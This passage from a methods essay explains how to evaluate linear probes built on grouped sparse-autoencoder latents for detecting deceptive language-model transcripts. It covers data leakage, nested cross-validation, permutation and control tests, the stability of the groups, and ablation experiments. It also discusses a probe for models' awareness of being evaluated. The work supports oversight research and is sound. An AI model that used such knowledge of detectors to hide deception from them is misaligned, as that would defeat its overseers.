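Groups that she revises after seeing results are harder to evaluate. Suppose a category of certainty expressions scores poorly, and she splits it after finding that it contains hedges as well as confident claims. The revision may be correct, but she used the labels of all 40 transcripts to make it, and cross-validating the new groups on the same transcripts cannot correct for that. If she can write the revision as a rule, such as "split any group whose latents have opposite effects", a program can apply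 it separately in each training fold. If it depends on her judgement, she needs new transcripts to test it. She also needs new transcripts if she shows the labelled ones to a language model and asks it to propose categories.

### Which leaks matter most

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets. For each dataset and leak, Roth ran cross-validation once correctly and once with the leak, and recorded the difference in AUC.

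| Leak | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting scaling, principal components or other label-free steps to all the data | 0.005 or less |
| Selecting features on all the data, in typical datasets | 0.001 |
| Selecting features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten examples | 0.018 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Copying test examples into the training data, at a rate of 10% | 0.013 to 0.026 |
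| Using random folds for data that change over time | 0.023 |

Roth concludes that textbooks worry too much about label-free steps and too little about choosing between models by their test scores. That may be right for ordinary tables of data, but the median dataset in the collection had 1,901 examples and only 18 features. The first three rows are therefore poor guides for someone with hundreds of features per example. Even within this collection, selecting features too early raised the AUC by up to 0.10 when there were about as many features as examples. The bias can be much larger, as in the textbook simulation with 100 features per example. Some evidence also contradicts Roth on label-free steps. In *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, cited by Moscovich and Rosset, Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015) found that computing principal components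 before splitting made results on gene data look too good.

Choosing a model by its test score distorted results more in small samples. In a separate experiment on subsamples, it raised the AUC by 0.115 with 50 examples, 0.083 with 100 and 0.053 with 2,000. Roth estimates that nearly all of the rise at 50 examples was luck, while most of the rise at 10,000 reflected real differences between the models.

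The exact figures are less certain than the ranking. With only one configuration to choose from, the leaky and correct procedures should have had the same average score, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower. Roth suggests this is noise, but the leaky procedure scored higher in only 20% of the datasets, so the two procedures probably differed in some other way.

### Choices that add up to a search

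Researchers can gradually end up picking a probe by its test score, though few would do so deliberately. Each choice seems like ordinary technical work, but combinations of four layers, two token positions, three merging rules, three numbers of groups and three penalties give 216 pipelines.

On 40 transcripts, the AUC of a probe with no skill varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of ten independent probes with no skill would typically score 0.64, and the best of 216 would score 0.76. Her pipelines share data and many settings, so reporting only the best would inflate the AUC by less than this, but it would still inflate it even if she cross-validated each pipeline correctly.

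Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured this effect on gene data. They combined ten standard classification methods with different gene rankings, numbers of genes and settings into 124 variants. They then shuffled the labels, so that the genes carried no information about them, and cross-validated every variant. The lowest error among the 124 had a median of 31% on colon data and 41% on prostate data. Always guessing the more common class would give an error of about 35% on the colon data, so the bias there is smaller than the 31% figure suggests.

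*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) distinguishes two ways labels can leak into a performance estimate. The more severe is to rank the features on all the data. The milder is to rank them on the training set only, but then pick the number of features that does best on the validation set and report that same score.

Choosing which examples to exclude can also bias a performance estimate. Ambroise and McLachlan found that the selection bias on the colon data almost vanished when they removed six samples with doubtful labels. They point out that any classifier will look good once the difficult examples are gone. A researcher who drops ambiguous transcripts after seeing which ones her probe gets wrong is fitting the test data.

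Choosing an SAE, including its training seed, is also part of feature selection. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs that differed only in their seed. In the most affected models, about 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second SAE. Someone who tries several SAEs and reports the one with the best deception latent has therefore searched many more latents than a single SAE contains.

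Published results suggest that such searches are common. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies that used machine learning to identify autistic people and found that those with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy. More data should normally make a classifier more accurate, so the pattern suggests biased estimates, although journals' preference for positive results could also produce it.

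### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets the researcher search without letting the search inflate her estimate. An inner loop chooses the settings, and an outer loop tests the result on transcripts that played no part in the choice. For her 40 transcripts, it could work like this:

1. Write down all the candidates before starting. For example, two layers, three values of K (5 groups, 10 groups or no reduction) and two penalties make 12 combinations. The groups come from separate unlabelled conversations.
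2. Divide the transcripts into five outer folds, each with four deceptive and four honest transcripts.
3. Set one outer fold aside and divide the other 32 transcripts into four inner folds of eight.
4. For each combination, train on three inner folds and test on the fourth. Repeat this for all four inner folds and average the AUC. Any step that uses labels, including scaling by within-class variation, sees only the 24 training transcripts.
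5. Take the combination with the highest average, refit it on all 32 transcripts and score the eight in the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five AUCs. This is the performance to report.
7. To get the final probe, run an ordinary cross-validation on all 40 transcripts to choose a combination, then fit it to all 40.

The first six steps require 245 fits, which take little time for a linear probe once she has saved the activations.

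The inner loop may choose layer 20 for one outer fold and layer 30 for another. That is acceptable because the reported AUC describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings. If the choices vary widely, though, she has little evidence that the final layer is the best one. The AUC estimate is also slightly pessimistic, since each tested probe was trained on 32 transcripts and the final one is trained on 40.

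The protection holds only if she keeps to the original candidates. If a disappointing result in step 6 leads her to add a third layer, she has used the outer folds to guide the search.

### Pairs and near-duplicates

Random folds give a fair estimate only if the transcripts are independent. If the dataset contains five rewordings of one deceptive conversation, they will probably end up in different folds, and the probe can classify a test transcript correctly because it was trained on a near-copy. In Roth's comparison, duplicates inflated the results of logistic regression less than those of decision trees, which memorise examples more easily. But a linear probe with more features than examples can also memorise its training set, so this result is little reassurance here.

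Matched pairs can have the opposite effect, lowering measured accuracy. Suppose each deceptive transcript has an honest version that differs in only a few words. If one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test transcript's closest match has the wrong label. A nearest-neighbour classifier could get every test transcript wrong even though a good probe exists.

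In both cases, all related transcripts should go in the same fold, including rewordings, pairs, excerpts from one conversation and transcripts built from one scenario. Cross-validation then also tests whether the probe works on new scenarios, which is usually what matters. If the 40 transcripts come from ten scenarios, the effective sample size may be closer to ten than 40.

### What a small test set can show

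Even without leakage, a small test set gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a probe classifies nine out of ten test transcripts correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.55 to 0.998. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.55 would still get nine or more right about 2.5% of the time. The table shows the interval for the same observed accuracy in larger test sets.

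| Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.55 to 0.998 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| 36 of 40 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.82 to 0.95 |

An AUC is similarly uncertain. By a common approximation, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.11 with five test examples per class and 0.05 with 20.

Comparing two probes on the same transcripts is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, but small differences remain hard to detect. Suppose an ordinary probe gets 32 of the 40 transcripts right and a grouped probe gets 36. The two might differ on only six transcripts, with the grouped probe right on five and the ordinary probe right on one. If the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 22% of the time. The gain of ten percentage points is therefore weak evidence that grouping helped.

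Cross-validation tests on all 40 transcripts, but the usual interval based on the variation between folds is too narrow because the calculation treats the folds as independent, even though their training sets overlap. In Roth's comparison, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true AUC only 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation between folds, without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds, raised this to about 87%. Roth estimated the true AUC on a held-out half of each dataset, and that estimate has its own sampling error, so the intervals are probably somewhat better than these figures suggest.

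### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how well the whole procedure would do if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The researcher shuffles the 40 labels at random, reruns every step that used them and records the AUC. She repeats this, say, 999 times. If 12 of the shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.013.

For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to rerun the selection of latents and the choice of layer, K and penalty, as well as the final fit. If she selects the latents with the real labels and shuffles only before fitting the probe, only the real run benefits from the search, and even pure noise would look highly significant. Groups built from unlabelled text can stay the same, because they don't depend on the labels.

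The average shuffled score is also a good check for leakage. Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and repeated the selection and classification. Without the correction, the estimated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The correction raised it to between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from guessing the classes in their actual proportions. If the researcher's shuffled runs average an AUC well above 0.5, her procedure is leaking label information.

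Label shuffling must account for related transcripts. If five versions of one conversation share a label, they should still share one after shuffling. Otherwise, recognising copies can improve the score in the real run but not in the shuffled runs, and this advantage will look like a real effect. For matched pairs, shuffling should randomly swap the two labels within each pair.

The same approach works for attributions. To test whether any of 200 candidate groups differs between deceptive and honest transcripts, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and record the largest of the 200 correlations each time. The largest correlation under the real labels should exceed at least 95% of these maxima. This test accounts for correlations between groups, which the rough formula for the chance maximum ignores.

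A permutation test doesn't detect confounds. If the deceptive transcripts are longer, length really does predict the label in the dataset. Shuffling the labels breaks that link, so a probe that detects only length can still score better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The test also can't repeat choices that the researcher made by hand and didn't write down.

### Holding out positives or fixing the settings

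The cleanest test would use transcripts that she sets aside at the start and scores only once. But holding out ten of her 20 deceptive transcripts leaves only ten for training. Even if the probe caught nine of the ten held out, the interval for the share of deceptive transcripts it detects would run from 0.55 to 0.998. Ambroise and McLachlan considered a separate test set impractical for samples as small as theirs. The software paper *nestedcv* (2023) makes the same point about medical data and recommends nested cross-validation because it tests on every example.

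A researcher can instead fix every setting in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did when they trained without a validation set. She then has only one pipeline to evaluate, so ordinary cross-validation gives a fair estimate of its performance, and she doesn't need to use any positive examples to choose settings. But she may choose a poor layer or number of groups.

The benefit of using validation data to choose between options depends on how much the options differ. Suppose two layers have true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83, and the error in their measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.06. Validation would pick the better layer 69% of the time, which raises the expected AUC by only 0.006 compared with picking at random. If the layers differed by 0.15, validation would pick the better one 99% of the time. Kantamneni and colleagues found that choosing by validation AUC barely worked at the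 smallest training sizes, which suggests that searching over options is rarely worthwhile with only a handful of labels.

With 40 transcripts, a reasonable compromise is to fix the merging rule, scaling and token position in advance and choose the layer, K and penalty by nested cross-validation, with two or three options each. With fewer than about ten positives, she should probably fix all six in advance. She can choose the settings on a related behaviour with plenty of labels, such as false answers to factual questions, and apply them unchanged to deception. This uses none of her deception labels, though the best layer for one behaviour may not be the best for another.

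Deceptive transcripts that turn up later can serve as a fresh test set if she has already frozen the probe. Honest transcripts are easier to collect, so she can hold out several hundred immediately to measure the false-alarm rate. If the probe raises no false alarms on 20 honest transcripts, the 95% interval for that rate extends up to 17%, compared with 1.2% if it raises none on 300.

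## Checking that the groups reflect the network

A grouped probe can predict deception well on new transcripts even if its categories are arbitrary. Arbitrary categories don't matter if the researcher only wants a detector. If she wants to claim that the network represents false excuses as one category, or to explain a lie with named groups, she needs evidence that the groups reflect the network. The table lists the available tests, roughly in order of the effort they take.

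| Test | Labels for the behaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups and directions | The existing 40 | Refitting the probe |
| Control labels | None for the control score, the existing 40 for comparison | Refitting the probe |
| Untrained network | The existing 40 | New activations and usually a new SAE |
| Stability | None | Repeating the clustering or training a second SAE |
| Data without the confound | Edited or newly labelled transcripts | Writing and checking examples |
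| Intervention on a group | None, but she needs a way to score outputs | Hundreds of model runs |
| Planted structure | None | Repeating the whole procedure many times |

### Random groups and random directions

The simplest control is to shuffle the latents among the groups, keeping the group sizes the same, and cross-validate the probe again. The shuffle should swap only latents that fire about equally often, because a group of common latents can carry more signal than a group of rare ones, whatever the latents mean. If at most four of 99 random groupings score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.05 or less.

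A probe can be accurate even when its groups are random. Suppose deception raises 2,000 of the 16,384 latents by 0.2 standard deviations each, and the latents are otherwise independent. Each of 50 random groups then contains about 40 of the affected latents. The sum of one group has an AUC of 0.62, but the sum of all 50 has an AUC of 0.99. The probe would be detecting a general rise in activity, so the names of its categories would not explain its accuracy. If the real groups do no better than random ones, the probe may still be useful, but its accuracy is not evidence for the categories. If they do clearly better, the grouping has collected related signal, though that signal could still be a confound.

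A random baseline needs many draws. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only a few random directions of the final activation and passed the result to the model's own classifier. As few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full representation, while other draws did much worse. A single draw could therefore set the baseline too high or too low to judge whether a result is real.

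Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe for whether a model is being tested with random directions. They computed the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions averaged about 0.5 at every layer. Random directions average 0.5 on any data, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely and their AUCs add up to 1, so the more useful result is that their scores also varied little. The comparison can't show that the probe detects evaluation, because benchmark prompts also differ from real chats in format and subject.

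In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues froze an SAE's decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent predicted a concept with 0.70 accuracy whether the directions were random or learned. A latent that predicts a concept well is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that latent's direction as a unit.

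Their most striking results come from a looser control, in which each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. This control matched ordinary SAEs at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72) and nearly matched them on how well a language model could describe the latents (0.87 against 0.90). But a direction that moves that far can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to its starting point, so these directions were far from random by the end. With fully frozen directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62.

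### Control labels

A control task, unlike a permutation test, uses arbitrary labels that the probe can still learn by recognising something irrelevant. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the idea for probes that predict parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

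| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten combinations of features | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The reduction in the second row worked. Limiting the probe to ten combinations lowered real accuracy by 0.2 points and memorisation by 7.2 points. However, the probe learned those combinations from nearly 40,000 labelled sentences, so the result doesn't carry over to 40 transcripts.

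The researcher could assign a random label to each scenario in her unlabelled conversations, draw 40 conversations from ten scenarios, and put some from each scenario in both the training and test sets. Her probe's average score over many such draws would be a control, measuring how easily it recognises scenarios. A useful grouping should lower this control score more than the score on the real labels. If both fall equally, the grouping has removed information indiscriminately.

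High control accuracy doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, which made it look like the least selective method, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information in a random task. If the labels depend on the word and the activations identify the word, the activations already contain much of that information.

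A control can also target a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main comparison had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. With several deceptive and honest transcripts per scenario, the researcher could shuffle her labels within scenarios in the same way.

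### Untrained networks

A transcript's words may be enough to predict its label, even if the network has learned nothing relevant. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can succeed on a rich set of arbitrary nonlinear functions of the input. A network with random weights computes such functions. To check for this, the researcher can run her transcripts through a copy of the network with random weights, then repeat the reduction and the probe. If the probe does equally well there, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned a concept. If it does much better on the trained network, training has made the distinction easier for the probe to detect.

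Convincing names don't show that the groups reflect the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared SAEs for trained and randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent, and they scored how well the description predicted where the latent fired. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. Sorting latents by description could therefore produce tidy categories even from a network that has learned nothing.

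However, latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks fired on more varied tokens in later layers. The random-network control is therefore most important for groups of single-word latents.

### Stability of the groups

If the groups reflect the network, they should stay much the same when the researcher changes the sample of unlabelled text or makes small changes to the clustering settings. She can measure the agreement between two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. It starts from the share of pairs of latents that both groupings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. With 50 equal groups, two unrelated groupings already agree on 96% of pairs, because most pairs are apart in both. The index corrects for this:

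(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If half of the pairs that share a group in one grouping also share one in the other, the two groupings can agree on 98% of all pairs while the index is only 0.49.

She should also check each category she plans to interpret, because the overall index can be high even when one group is unstable. To measure a single group's overlap, she can divide the number of latents in both versions by the number in at least one. If two versions of a group each have ten latents and share eight, their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

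Low agreement means that the group boundaries depend on arbitrary choices, so she shouldn't interpret them, although the groups may still help a probe. High agreement rules out this problem but doesn't show that the groups are meaningful. For example, sorting latents by how often they fire would produce almost perfectly stable groups.

### Stability across SAEs

Training a new SAE is a harder test because the latents change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents fired less often and responded more to fragments of words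 and punctuation. When the team repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so they could use stability to detect a failure that good descriptions can miss.

The amount of training data matters too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. These are the results for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

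| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK SAE | Shared latents, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller budgets hardly affected how well the best single latent predicted a concept. A probe can therefore perform well even when most latents change between training runs. In two of the three matched pairs the paper illustrates, the latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. With different starting weights, the overlap might be even lower.

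Delisle and Tan identify massive activations as one source of instability, because different SAEs reconstruct the same dominant component with different latents. Instability also rose with the number of latents active at a time in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted stability with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. A researcher who can't train a second SAE could use such statistics to screen latents.

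Groups may be more stable than their members. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents in different SAEs occupy much the same subspace, though their individual directions differ. A group that covers this shared subspace could survive retraining, but one that contains only half of the latents in it would not. To test a group without matching individual latents, the researcher can form the same category in two SAEs and correlate its total activation in one with its total activation in the other across a few thousand unlabelled conversations.

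Features with similar directions can have different effects on the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) matched latents between SAEs trained with different seeds on two vision models. Li removed each latent and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

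A cheaper check compares what the two latents add to the activations at the SAE's own layer. If c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative squared difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Even when the directions are identical and the strengths are equal, this falls below a quarter only if ρ is at least 0.875. This rule wrongly predicted the result of the output test for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. The researcher could compare two groups the same way by summing the contributions of each group's members.

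### Data without the confound

*Pretty Linear Liars* lists failure to replicate on new prompts as one sign that a direction is spurious. Another sign is that the direction's covariance with the label is no larger than its standard error. A direction that reflects a confound usually shows neither sign, so the test has to break the correlation between the confound and the label.

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, described an early case in 2024. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count and italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of the examples it was active in were harmless.

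Removing the latent and retraining made the classifier worse on several synthetic test sets but made no difference on human-written prompts. A drop in test accuracy after removing a suspect latent therefore doesn't show that the latent was legitimate, because the test set may share the confound. The team then added each of three academic-sounding endings to 300 harmful prompts, producing 900 new ones. The classifiers, including the one that used ordinary activations instead of latents, rated almost all of these harmless.

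In a more recent case, Heidari and colleagues used a probe to detect whether a model was being tested, averaging its score over all the tokens in a prompt. In the middle layers of one model, the orientation that worked for mathematics and trivia benchmarks reversed on an honesty benchmark, where the AUC was about 0.3. Such a probe shouldn't change sign with the test, so it was probably responding partly to some other property of the prompts.

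Grouping can hide this kind of problem. Suppose a category for excuses contains one latent for false excuses and one for polite apologies. The first fires on 10 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and on no honest ones. The second fires on 16 deceptive and 4 honest transcripts, because most of the lies happen to come from customer-service scenarios. The researcher then edits the transcripts so apologies appear in half of each class. The table assumes that the two latents fire independently within each class.

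| Input | AUC, original transcripts | AUC, edited transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole category | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| False-excuse latent | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Apology latent | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Splitting the category into its two latents shows that, after the edit, one predicts deception as well as before and the other no longer predicts it at all. The second latent was tracking the confound, but it looked like the better detector on the original data. The category as a whole still predicts deception after the edit, so anyone looking only at its score could mistake it for a real concept that generalises imperfectly.

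Editing existing transcripts keeps their labels, so this test can take much less work than finding 40 new lies, but she should check that each edit leaves the deception intact. The test covers only the confounds she thinks of, and reading the texts that most activate each group can suggest more to test. Pruning latents by their descriptions can also help, but the living-room example showed that a latent with an accurate description can still fail on new data.

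### Intervening on a group

A group can track a concept without affecting what the network does. To test this, the researcher can remove all the group's latents at once and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size, firing frequency and strength. With 40 transcripts and 20 random groups, this takes 840 runs. The test needs no labels, but a person or program has to judge whether each output is deceptive.

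In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on Gemma-2-2B. They looked for latents active across many versions of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They set these latents to zero at the last token and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that it couldn't cause the change. The model had answered all the test questions correctly beforehand. The table shows four of the twelve combinations of task and SAE type.

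| Task and SAE type | Latents removed | Accuracy without the group | Average accuracy without a matched random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Translation, TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Labelling by example, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing a rule, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

In all twelve cases, removing the chosen group did more damage than removing a random group did on average. This is good evidence that the groups matter to the tasks, but not that every member does. It also doesn't show that a group's label is accurate, and ADAG produced misleading labels for the pills prompt.

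If removing a group has no effect, the network may still use the concept, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the activation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed a probe's direction from small sequence models and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

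Even this more thorough removal can be inconclusive. When Rozanova and colleagues used the same method to remove the correct answer from the final activation, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points in one model and 16.5 in another. The researcher also can't apply it reliably with 40 labels, because a new probe might perform at chance for lack of data even if the information is still present. She could try the method on a related behaviour that has many labels.

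Steering, which strengthens a group instead of removing it, can reveal an effect that correlations don't show. Heidari and colleagues' probe scores barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested, but adding the probe's direction during generation raised the rating of such mentions by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. At high strengths, one model produced empty responses. A steering experiment should therefore include random directions of the same length and a check that the text still makes sense.

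To check whether a group's members have similar effects, the researcher can remove them one at a time and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change. Hoang and colleagues use the average cosine similarity between such changes to compare one latent's effects across contexts, and the same measure works for the members of a group. In a group of ten, the average is 1 if all members shift the scores in the same direction, 0.29 if eight shift them one way and two the opposite way, and −0.11 if the split is five and five. A low value is a reason to inspect the group for members with opposite effects before merging it.

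A good group can have low similarity between its members. Hoang and colleagues found that few latents have the same effect in every context. A latent that helps to copy a word will favour whichever word the prompt contains, so its effects point in many directions even though its function stays the same. The researcher should compare members on the same transcripts and, if the average similarities are low, also measure the members' effect on deception directly.

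### Planted structure

The tests so far can't measure how often the procedure finds the right groups, because nobody knows the true ones. In planted data, the researcher chooses them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The directions varied widely in frequency, as in real networks. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with 3,200 latents each, and all four explained about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare form of deception may have no latent to put in a group.

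SAEs can recover some planted directions only as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 directions in 32 dimensions and put 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every SAE, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered something close to the plane. In a case like this, the researcher can trust the group but shouldn't interpret its individual latents.

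She can adapt the test to her own problem by adding ten new directions to a copy of her unlabelled activations. She never adds more than one at a time, so that they imitate ten forms of deception that don't occur together. She then trains an SAE on the result, forms the groups and fits the probe to 40 examples, half of them with a planted direction. She repeats the probe fit on 100 different samples to see how often 40 labels are enough, and on another 100 samples with random labels to see how often the procedure reports a group when there is nothing to find.

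Artificial directions have no meaning, so they can't test a grouping based on descriptions. To test one, she needs to take a real property that can be labelled automatically, such as the first letter of a word, and check whether the procedure groups the latents that carry it. Passing this test doesn't guarantee success on deception, but a procedure that fails on such a clear-cut property is unlikely to find the right groups in her 40 transcripts.
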